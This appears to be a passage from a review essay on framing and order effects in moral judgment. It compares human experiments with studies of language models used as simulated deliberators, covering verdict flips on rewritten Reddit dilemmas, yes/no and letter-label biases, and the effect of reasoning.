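Order can also affect moral judgments in cases that don't involve killing. Demaree-Cotton describes a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron in which a man selling his car lies to the buyer about a manufacturing defect. Participants judged the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who started with the stranger, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who started with the friend.

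### Expertise and reflection

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The 2015 study gave expertise a better chance to reduce these effects by using famous cases and telling half the participants to reflect. Those participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were asked to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case.

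Philosophers who already knew the problems, called themselves experts on them or said they had held a stable opinion showed both effects about as strongly as anyone else. Among ethics specialists, the share who rated the two trolley cases the same was 30 percentage points higher when Switch came second, compared with 10 points higher among other philosophers, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

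Reflection did change people's judgments, but it didn't make them depend less on order. Participants took about twice as long, and the share who rated the two trolley cases the same fell from 54% to 39%. The reflection was brief, however, with a median of 98 seconds for the first trolley case, so the result is little evidence of what a week of reading and argument would do.

In 2012 the order of the cases also seemed to change which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. Of those who had read the side-effect cases first, 62% agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, against 46% of those who had read them last. This result did not replicate in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%, with no detectable effect. The effects on judgments of particular cases have held up better. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a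 guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies confirmed that philosophers are as prone to these effects as lay people.

### Whether the shifts make moral intuitions unreliable

Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, drew a drastic conclusion from such experiments. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument in five steps:

1. A moral intuition that someone forms under unreliable conditions, and should realise is formed that way, is justified only if the person can infer it from other beliefs.
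2. Conditions are unreliable if framing sways the intuitions that people form in them.
3. Framing sways moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. People should realise this.
5. In all those situations, then, a moral intuition is justified only if the person can infer it from other beliefs.

The argument from framing effects is an objection to moral intuitionism, the view that we can be justified in believing some moral claims without deriving them from anything else. Someone who approves of diverting the trolley under one description but would have condemned it under an equivalent one must be wrong in one of the two cases, whether or not diverting it is right.

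Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step and disputes the second and third. She argues that we trust our eyesight despite illusions because they rarely decide what we see, and that the reliability of moral judgments likewise depends on how likely a frame is to decide them. She estimates this from the gap between the two groups in each experiment. If 88% agree in one order and 66% in the other, she infers a 22% chance that a given person's answer depended on the order. Across the significant effects she collected, the chance that the frame decided the answer averages 20%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief loses its justification when its chance of error reaches 45%, and most of these judgments are well below that.

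The 80% figure depends on which experiments are included. She excludes the disease problem because she thinks asking which programme people favour is different from asking what is morally right. By her method, only 50% of Tversky and Kahneman's participants would have kept their answer. McDonald and colleagues count such choices as moral judgments when other people's lives are at stake, and criticise her for missing many published studies.

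They also object to her inference from groups to individuals, and here I think they are clearly right.

The difference between two groups shows only the net effect of order. With 88% in one order and 66% in the other, the share of people whose answer depends on the order could be anywhere from 22% to 46%, because some may switch in each direction and cancel out. Demaree-Cotton's method assumes that nobody switches against the general trend. Without that assumption, her 78% for the car sale is the largest possible share of people whose answer doesn't depend on the order, and the true share could be as low as 54%.

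Measuring how far wording and order move a person's moral judgments requires showing both versions of a case to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Even people whose verdict doesn't change may hold it more or less firmly under a different frame, which Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, considers a problem for moral philosophy in itself.

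For the same reason, a designer can't directly compare a simulator's flip rate with the net shift that most human experiments report. The flip rate counts every simulated deliberator who changes sides, but changes in opposite directions cancel out in a net shift. If a simulator flips 24% of verdicts and real people's approval moves by 20 points, their judgments may still differ greatly in stability. Excess sensitivity therefore compares shares of approval, not flip rates.

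### What a faithful simulation should reproduce

The table collects human shifts from the experiments above, and adds one by Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) that Demaree-Cotton reports.

| Change | Answer counted | Share giving it | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem: "saved" to "die" | choose the gamble | 28% to 78% | 50 |
| Disease or meltdown, philosophers: "saved" to "die" | choose the gamble | 32% to 79% | 47 |
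| Trolley problem: the agent is "you" or "John" | killing one to save five is permissible | 65% to 90% | 25 |
| Car sale: stranger first or friend first | lying to a friend is worse | 88% to 66% | 22 |
| Switch before Push, or after it | the two are equally good or bad | 24% to 45% | 21 |
| Footbridge: most or least acceptable case first | the agent should not push | 76% to 80% | 4, not significant |

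The shifts in people's judgments range from almost nothing to 50 points, so a faithful simulator has to match the size of each one. A simulator that shifted 20 points in every case would match the published average but be wrong about the footbridge case. Some influences should barely change its judgments. *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* pooled 50 studies that exposed people to something disgusting but unrelated, such as a bad smell, before or while they judged a moral case. The effect was $d = 0.11$, and it disappeared after correction for publication bias.

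The same change in wording can shift different groups in opposite directions. In another experiment that Demaree-Cotton tabulates, by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, an agent can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% said the agent was obliged to shoot when the agent was "you" and 53% when it was "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. A simulated philosopher whose answers shifted like a non-philosopher's would therefore be inaccurate. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect, since people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

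Changing the word for the judgment probably changes the question too. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, people who read 15 short cases were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". A designer who asks one simulated panel about blame and another about wrongness should expect their answers to differ.

There is little human data on quarrels like those on Reddit. Of the effects that McDonald and colleagues could sort, 214 came from cases with lives at stake and 25 from cases without. Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less in everyday matters, where people have firm opinions, but says that this needs testing. The 25 effects give her little support, because their average $d$ of 0.43 was not significantly lower than the 0.51 for cases with lives at stake. The experiments above also leave out some of the changes that designers make most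 often. They varied the order of the cases, not the order of the possible answers. They also replaced "John" with "you", which makes the reader the agent, whereas retelling a narrator's story in the third person does not.

The samples are also narrow. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, 98% of participants were American. McDonald and colleagues note that psychologists recruit mainly American undergraduates. They found no significant difference between students and other people, but they did not compare countries. Anyone simulating South Korean citizens, as Jang and colleagues did, would have to use a baseline measured largely on Americans or collect one in South Korea.

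## Model experiments that retell the dilemma or change the instructions

Psychologists have hardly tested some of the edits that designers of simulated panels make most often, such as retelling a Reddit quarrel in the third person or moving the instructions to the system message. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried both on language models. They rewrote each of 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in eleven ways and collected 129,156 verdicts on the rewrites from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. None of the models played a persona, so the results show how strongly the models react to these edits without one. The paper came out in March 2026, but the models date from September 2024 to April 2025, so they are now about a year and a half old or older.

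### Eleven rewrites of each dilemma

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the dilemmas. Each prompt asked for one kind of edit and told it to keep the events unchanged. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not use Gemini to judge the results, because models may favour text they wrote.

| Edit | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a background sentence | the narrator's height, age and weight | 7.9% |
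| Change a trivial detail | the conversation now happens over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | the weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| Remove the forum's language, keep "I" | "AITA for..." becomes "Am I at fault for..." | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | "I" becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |
| Narrator expresses guilt | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| Others blame the narrator | friends say the narrator overreacted | 11.6% |
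| Narrator admits a habit | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| Narrator claims innocence | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Others back the narrator | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
| Other party has a habit | "They've done this kind of thing before" | 10.6% |

Each model judged every original post three times, and its majority verdict became the baseline. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left out cases in which all three verdicts differed. Each model then judged each rewrite once, and any verdict that differed from the baseline counted as a flip, even a change from "self at fault" to "all at fault".

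Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites. Both found that all 100 kept the core conflict, and they agreed on passing 94 overall. They were much less consistent at spotting unintended changes. One reviewer flagged 19 rewrites and the other 8, and their rate of agreement implies that they flagged only one in common. The audit is good evidence that Gemini kept the core conflict, but weak evidence that it made no other unintended changes.

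### Which verdicts flipped

The three surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, only a little more than noise would, while the two changes of narration flipped 24.3%. The rate for narration ranged from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen. The six sentences meant to sway the judge flipped 10.8%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the narration changed.

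Of the verdict changes that the rewrites caused, 58% switched the narrator from blamed to cleared or the reverse. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1, which tended to move between neighbouring verdicts, and 78% for Qwen, which seldom used intermediate verdicts.

Verdicts that blame everybody or nobody seem to be the least stable, but the paper's numbers conflict. It twice describes "no one at fault" as the most fragile verdict, with a flip rate of 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in the other. Only 54.0% fits that ranking, since "all at fault" flips 50.6% of the time. Yet the higher figure doesn't fit the overall flip rate of 12.4%. "Other at fault" makes up 55.6% of baseline verdicts and flips 8.9% of the time, and every other verdict has a listed rate of 29.8% or more, so the overall rate should be at least 18%. The ranking is plausible, because a verdict that clears everyone often means the simulator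 had no firm leaning, but neither percentage is safe to use.

### The caffeinated tea

In the paper's main example, the narrator's girlfriend of three years gets severe anxiety from caffeine. He is making himself tea when she asks for an Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and gently tries to change her mind. She is upset, feels judged, and worries that she couldn't come to him if she became anxious later. He ends the post by asking whether he was the asshole for questioning her decision.

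Three of the four models gave the verdict "no one at fault", and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. Gemini then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", which was meant to help the narrator. After this edit, the three models that had blamed no one switched to blaming him ("self at fault"). Claude described him as "paternalistic", and Qwen described him as "judgmental and unsupportive". Across the eleven rewrites of this dilemma and the four models, 26 of 44 verdicts flipped.

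The backfire also occurs on average, but it is much smaller than in this example. Claims of innocence raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points, and reports that other people blamed the narrator raised it by 4.3. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. Human readers might well do the same, but nobody showed them the rewrites, so it is impossible to say how much of the shift is excess sensitivity.

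The edit also deleted a sign of doubt when it added a claim of innocence, because the prompt told Gemini to remove anything that contradicted the new sentence. In another post, Gemini cut the words "I felt bad for blowing up". A narrator who regrets an outburst has behaved somewhat differently from one who doesn't, so a judge could reasonably treat the two posts differently.

### Which retellings keep the moral facts

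The 24.3% for changes of narration is the study's most striking result on rewrites, but also the hardest to interpret, because the labels changed along with the story and can affect a verdict on their own. The prompt for original posts introduced the text as a submission to "Am I the Asshole" and offered the forum's tags. The prompt for rewrites called the text an ethical dilemma and offered new labels such as "Not_At_Fault" or "Main_At_Fault".

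The original posts are already in the first person, so the rewrite that keeps "I" doesn't change the narrator. It only removes the forum's language and adds the new question and labels, yet it flipped 21.3% of verdicts. Retelling in the third person flipped 27.3%. Flip rates can't simply be added or subtracted, but the change of narrator may account for only a few points of the 27.3%, with the rest coming from the change of genre and answer format.

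A third-person retelling can also lose facts. In one post, the narrator's ex gave the narrator an old gaming chair and said after the break-up to keep it. The rewrite, at least as the paper prints it, calls the ex "their partner" and omits when the partner said to keep the chair, which may determine who owns it. The prompt also asked Gemini to refer to people by role, so readers may no longer learn whether they are men or women.

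Even the surface edits aren't always harmless. One deleted a sentence about height, age and weight from a post about body image, where it might affect how a judge sees a remark. By contrast, a sensible judge may count most of the persuasive sentences as evidence.

Unrelated text makes a cleaner test. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, mildly emotional stories before moral questions. The stories, such as an account of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, had no bearing on the questions. On 250 Reddit posts, unpleasant stories raised the probability of the verdict "all at fault" by 7.1 points in Gemma 3 4B, a small model, compared with no story. GPT-4.1 showed no significant shift.

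The largest effect came from clear-cut choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. After an unpleasant story, Llama 3.2 3B was over 30 points less likely to follow the moral rule. But pleasant and neutral stories also lowered its score, and no model scored much more than 10 points lower after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from having extra text in the prompt, whatever its mood. On this evidence, an incidental detail such as the weather should have little effect on a larger model.

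Asking the simulator to take a side is a much bigger change than altering the narration. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) told GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick to imagine being the narrator or the narrator's opponent, and each model tended to shift blame to the other party. People in real quarrels do this too, so the shift is weak evidence of a fault in the simulator.

### Context that moves people

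Some changes of context do give people a reason to judge differently. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared how 22 models and 132 survey participants responded to such changes. They used 302 short dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, and GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each.

In one dilemma, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. The first variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. Another adds a recording of the hostages' terrified screams. In the last, the hostages are "your family". Sauter and Schirmer asked each model about every version 60 times, using three question formats and both answer orders to average out the effects of format and order. They then measured how much more often the model chose to break the rule.

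Both the models and the people moved towards breaking the rule. The table gives the average shifts in percentage points. The averages cover different sets of dilemmas. People saw 20, the group averages for models cover 108, and the figures for GPT-5.1 cover every dilemma that had the variation.

| Added to the dilemma | People | 7 proprietary models | 15 open models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
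| Good consequences | 8.3 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| A close relationship | 12.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

The models respond most to a stated benefit, whereas people seem to respond most to a close relationship. Measured by excess sensitivity, the typical model is about right on consequences but too stable on relationships, where the proprietary models have an excess of around −6 points. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the study, moved less than people did on all three.

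The survey is too small to settle the ranking for people, though. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 19 points for the relationship shift and 4 to 13 for consequences, so a larger sample could easily change the order. Participants were mostly young Europeans and were told to follow their intuition. They might have given stated consequences more weight if they had thought more carefully.

Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether the models shifted on the same dilemmas as people, and found little sign of it. For each model and variation, they correlated the model's shifts with people's shifts across the 20 dilemmas. Only 6 of the 66 correlations reach 0.45, roughly the threshold for statistical significance with 20 cases. GPT-5.1's correlations are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.03.

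Much of this mismatch could be noise in the human data. Each participant saw one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people judged each version. With groups that small, the difference between two shares has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the average shift, so even a perfect simulator would correlate only modestly with the survey.

The individual cases are more suggestive. In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, people shifted moderately when they read that a ban would prevent harm, while some models reversed their preference. In dilemmas with an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger, people's judgments shifted a lot under all three variations, while the models' judgments barely changed. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training models to follow instructions also makes them defer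 to orders inside a story. If so, that training would make a simulated soldier more obedient than a real one.

### Changes of instruction

In their second experiment, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the posts the same and changed the instructions. The default prompt asked for a verdict and then a paragraph explaining it. One alternative reversed the order. Another put the instructions in the system message, and a third removed them, so the model received only the post and gave open-ended advice. The table gives the share of verdicts that differed from those under the default prompt, for 100 posts per model.

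| Model | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system message | Free-form advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| Average | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions matter more than any retelling. They may be right, but the comparison isn't like for like. They chose these posts so that each of GPT-4.1's four main verdicts made up a quarter of the sample. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts are "other at fault", which is by far the most stable verdict. The sample therefore contains many more borderline cases, so the 8.3% noise floor from the full collection is probably too low for it.

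Reversing the order is the cleanest of the three changes because it barely alters the prompt's wording. Under the default prompt, the model gives a verdict tag and then defends it, so the explanation can't affect the verdict. When the explanation comes first, the model writes the verdict as a continuation of it. Many verdicts changed, but many of the changes must have cancelled out, because the share blaming exactly one side fell only from 71.0% under the default prompt to 67.2% when the explanation came first.

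Moving the instructions to the system message changed many verdicts, especially for GPT-4.1, which changed 39% of its verdicts although it was the most consistent model when rerun without changes. Some of this effect may come from wording. The paper describes the moved instructions as identical, but the two templates in its appendix differ. The system-message template shortens every definition, and for "no one at fault" it drops the remark that nobody needs to be held accountable. The 22.5% therefore measures the combined effect of the move and a light edit.

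A designer can also change the task without meaning to. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cases in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. It asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would. All six models nearly always judged reporting to be right, with median rates above 90%. They predicted that people report much less often, and less still as the relationship becomes closer. The models' own decisions were closer to their judgments of what is right than to these predictions. Different answers to the three questions are no sign of instability, but a designer who asks a simulated sister "Do you report it?" may get a judgment of what is right instead of a prediction of what a sister would do.

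### Turning advice into verdicts

Free-form advice has no tag, so the 55.0% figure depends on how the replies were sorted. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had GPT-4.1-mini sort each reply into one of the five verdicts, though a table note in their paper names Gemini as the sorter. The sorting prompt defined the categories and gave an example of each. A reply that criticised only the narrator counted as "self at fault", one that criticised both sides as "all at fault", and one that gave advice without judging anyone as "no verdict".

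The two human coders also found this sorting hard. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed over whether a reply blamed only the narrator or everyone, and over whether it found no one at fault or declined to judge.

The sorting model did worse. It matched one coder on 48% of 59 checked replies and the other on 56%, with kappas of 0.36 and 0.47. It put 40% of the replies under "no verdict", compared with 15% to 19% for the coders. The sorting would therefore produce many apparent flips even if a model's advice always expressed the same judgment as its tag, so the 55.0% is not a usable estimate of how often the judgment changed.

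The change in who gets the blame is better supported. Under the default prompt, 38.2% of verdicts blamed the narrator alone, compared with 9.2% with free-form advice. The sorting model placed 21.0% of the replies to unaltered posts under "no verdict". Even if all of those replies had really blamed the narrator, the total would be only about 30%, so overuse of that category can't explain the whole fall. The sorting was also far more reliable on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.90 against the human coders. Among the flips that changed whether the narrator was blamed, 775 cleared the narrator and 100 blamed them.

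The most likely explanation is that a model without instructions writes as a helpful assistant and comforts the person asking, but writes as a judge when asked for a verdict. Simulated panels often use both formats, with speeches in free prose followed by a ballot with fixed options. The same model might therefore sympathise with the cat's owner for three rounds and then vote against them, although van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test panels.

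### Reasoning models

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether models change their verdicts less often when they work through the dilemma before answering. They gave 1,200 posts and rewrites to o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, all from early 2025, using the three sets of instructions that ask for a verdict. Overall, 19.4% of verdicts flipped, not far below the rates of the ordinary models.

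A better comparison uses models that differ only in whether they reason. Claude gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in 67.8% of cases without extended thinking and in 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so in 58.6% of cases, and R1, the reasoning model built on V3, in 61.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but the two models differ in more than reasoning.

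The models' written reasoning may help explain why the gain is so small. The models gave the same answer under different instructions in 37.9% of the cases where they reconsidered their view every time, and in 76.2% of the cases where they never did. Reconsidering probably doesn't cause the instability, since the dilemmas that make a model hesitate are also the ones where its answer changes most easily.

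Sauter and Schirmer found similarly little change in how models respond to added context. Turning reasoning on changed GPT-5.1's shifts by no more than 1.5 points. The same was true of Qwen3-8B, except that its response to stated consequences fell from 17.5 points to 11.6, closer to the 8.3 points that people moved.

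## Model experiments that change the order, labels and wording of the answers

The designer of the cat panel can change only the closing question. "Should the narrator keep the cat?" and "Should the narrator give up the cat?" offer the same choice, so anyone who answers "yes" to one should answer "no" to the other. If a simulator tends to answer "no" to both questions, its answers would favor giving up the cat in the first case and keeping it in the second.

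In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to emulate people's decisions in realistic dilemmas, or to advise on them, and compared the answers with those of real people. The first study in their preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. In the second study, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so the phrasing of the question influenced the decision even when the physical action stayed the same.

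If the question is whether to act, a preference for doing nothing and a preference for the word "no" produce the same answer. An experimenter can tell them apart only by rephrasing the question so that "no" means acting.

People also prefer doing nothing, but less strongly than models do. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the preference for one answer word appears across models, prompting methods and types of dilemma, but not in human responses. Since people's answers barely change, almost all of the shift in the models' answers counts as excess sensitivity.

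### Separating the judgment from the pull

Huang took most of the dilemmas from the same study for a much larger experiment. Each of the 20 dilemmas offers two actions, one that breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good and one that keeps the rule. The ten models, in 23 configurations, answered 1.35 million prompts about them. The main analysis covers 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two veterinary ones.

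The basic unit is the *flip pair*, two prompts that pose the same decision but differ in one feature of the answer. For example, one asks "Do you approve?" of breaking the rule, so that "yes" favours breaking it, and the other asks "Do you oppose?", so that "no" favours breaking it. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model favours breaking the rule when that answer is "yes", and $p_-$ the probability when it is "no". Then

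$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ estimates the model's stance on the dilemma and $b$ its bias towards "yes". Both run from −1 to +1.

Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time ($p_+ = 0.9$) and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 30% of the time ($p_- = 0.3$), so $z = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$. The model slightly favours breaking the rule, but its bias towards "yes" is much stronger, since it also says "yes" to "Do you oppose?" 70% of the time. A designer would report 90% support after asking only about approval, but 30% after asking only about opposition. For a model that answers consistently, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are equal and $b$ is zero.

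### Statements that can both be false

The same arithmetic helps interpret an audit of negated questions. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with a proposal. The proposal took the form "They should do X" in one version and "They should not do X" in another. Each model answered each version 30 times. Agreeing with the first version or disagreeing with the second counted as endorsing the action.

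Four small open-weight models endorsed the action 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". They disagreed with about three quarters of the statements under either wording, so they had almost no overall stance ($z$ = 0.01) but tended to disagree ($b$ = −0.53). Under a more complicated wording (they should not pursue a goal if it means doing X), the measured endorsement reached 100%, but that wording changes more than the negation.

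However, disagreeing with both statements isn't always a mistake. Someone who thinks that reporting a colleague is permissible but not required can reject both "They should report him" and "They should not report him". Elkins and Chun acknowledge this, but reply that human coders found an explicit judgment of permissibility in only 1 of 198 answers. The coders also found that the reasons contradicted the model's own decision in 13% of the answers. The agree-or-disagree measure overstated endorsement by 38%, because a model that hedges or declines must still agree or disagree. The true swing is therefore probably smaller than 53 points, though the coding confirmed that there is one.

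The commercial models were mostly steadier, but they agreed with one another on only 73% of answers under "should" and 59% under "should not", so the choice of simulator matters more under the negated wording. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the sensitivity. That makes sense if the wording changes which answer the model favors, because temperature 0 removes only the randomness in sampling.

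### A word, a place on the page, a letter or a verdict

A pull towards "no" can have several causes. The model may favour the word itself, or it may favour whatever the prompt prints last, which in "Answer yes or no" is also "no". To separate these, Huang ran the approve/oppose pair twice, once with "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the values of $b$ under the two orders, then

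$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

Changing the order of the answers reverses a preference for a position but not a preference for a word, so the position preference remains in the difference and the word preference remains in the sum. The two parts add up to $d_1$, the result of a test that uses only the usual order.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest such figure, −0.91. Since no probability exceeds 1, the model must have said "no" at least 91% of the time both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. The −0.91 is the sum of a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. Printing "no" first would therefore reduce the bias to −0.49, because the pull towards the last option would then favour "yes". The data are incomplete, since only 43% of the planned sets of matched prompts produced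 a readable answer in every version.

Rerunning the prompt would not have revealed the problem. When Huang sent Sonnet 4.5 identical prompts two weeks apart, 98.8% of the answers matched.

Even with the order balanced, "yes" is both a word and a verdict. A model might say "yes" because it favours the word or because it favours affirming whatever it is asked. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters. The prompt asks whether the model approves and tells it to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Varying the verb, the meaning of the letters and the order in which they appear gives eight versions, and each possible influence can be read from all eight together:

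- The pull towards a letter is the share of "A" answers minus the share of "B" answers. "A" means yes in half the versions and no in the other half.
- The pull towards a position is the share of answers that choose the option printed first minus the share that choose the other.
- The pull towards the affirmative verdict is the share of answers that mean yes minus the share that mean no.
- The stance is the share of answers that favour breaking the rule minus the share that favour keeping it.

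The eight versions balance the pulls, so each one cancels out of the other measures. The table shows five configurations run without reasoning. Negative numbers mean a pull towards "no", the letter B or the option printed last.

| Model | Usual test, yes/no | Affirmative verdict, A/B | Letter A | First position, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | +0.04 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
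| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.26 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 | +0.22 | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | +0.42 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

The three models that looked nearly unbiased on the usual test had a considerable pull towards the affirmative verdict, while those that looked worst had almost none. GPT-5.6-Luna affirmed 71% of the time, a pull of +0.42, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The pull persisted with other pairs of labels, such as 1 and 2, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42 across five pairs and three levels of reasoning effort.

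The usual test may miss less than Luna's result suggests, because "yes" is also the affirmative verdict. If Luna favoured affirming in every format, it should have said "yes" too often on the usual test, and it didn't. A bias towards the word "no" could have cancelled the effect, but Huang reports that Luna's bias towards answer words runs in the opposite direction to the other models'. Luna's preference for affirming may therefore depend on having letters stand for the verdicts. If so, the usual test is a fair guide when ballots are yes-or-no, but a poor one if the designer then switches to letters.

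A retest in the supplement supports this caution. The main experiment changes one word, from "approve" to "oppose", while the retest replaces the whole question with one about the opposite action, as Cheung and colleagues did. Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.13, a level that chance could explain. On the yes-or-no questions, where Luna had shown almost no bias, a bias of −0.29 towards "no" appeared. Under the same change, the overall figure went from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. These biases depend on both the model and the way the question is asked, so a designer can't correct for them with one number per simulator.

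Different labels have different effects. Claude Opus 5 without reasoning chose B over A in 66% of its answers, a margin of 0.32, but showed no preference between 1 and 2. The direction of order effects also varies. On yes-or-no questions, the Gemini models leaned towards the option printed first, while the larger position effects among Claude models all favoured the last. The same model could lean the other way when the labels changed.

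### Why a small bias is not always good news

A change of wording flips more verdicts on close calls, so averages like these depend on the choice of dilemmas. Huang models a flip pair with a curve,

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is the stance that the model shows when it rates the two courses on a scale, $m$ is how far the wording pushes it, and $s$ is how gradually it switches from one side to the other. With $m = 0.3$ and $s = 0.3$, an undecided model ($\theta = 0$) favours breaking the rule 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other, so $b$ is 0.46. If its stance is 0.9, the figures are 98% and 88%, and $b$ is only 0.10.

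The curve also shows that a strong push can make $z$ understate a model's leaning. For a model with a stance of 0.3 and the same $s$, $z$ is 0.46 when $m = 0$. When $m = 0.9$, $z$ falls to 0.10 and $b$ rises to 0.86. Averaging the two questions still gives the right side, but the model now looks nearly indifferent.

Fitting the curve distinguishes models with similar average word bias. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had almost no word bias even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. This is fairly good evidence that the word has little effect, though a modest effect remains possible (the estimate of $m$ is −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09). Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but the fit suggests sizeable pulls towards "no" and towards the first option, which rarely changed an answer because only three dilemmas were close calls. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning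 switches from one side to the other so abruptly that the data hardly constrain $m$.

Huang then used the curve fitted to Haiku 4.5 to predict its biases on ten new dilemmas before reading any of its yes-or-no answers to them. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32. These averages were close partly because errors cancelled out. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word effect and 0.39 for the position effect. For position, reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have worked better than the curve. Someone who measured Haiku's bias on a set of test cases could therefore estimate roughly how large it would be over many new ones, but could not correct the verdict on an individual dilemma such as the one about the cat.

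### What reasoning changed

Models often wrote no reasoning even when asked to reason. With effort set to low, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no working text on 96.5% of calls and Sonnet 5 on 99.1%. Given a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. Designers should check the logs before reporting that simulated people "reasoned before voting".

When models wrote out substantial reasoning, their large biases on yes-or-no questions shrank. The overall figure moved towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. Elkins and Chun report a similar gain on negated statements, where the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive than the non-reasoning version. These improvements are larger than those van Nuenen and Sachdeva saw when they moved the instructions, perhaps because a model that writes out its reasons is less likely to be influenced by whatever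 comes last in the prompt.

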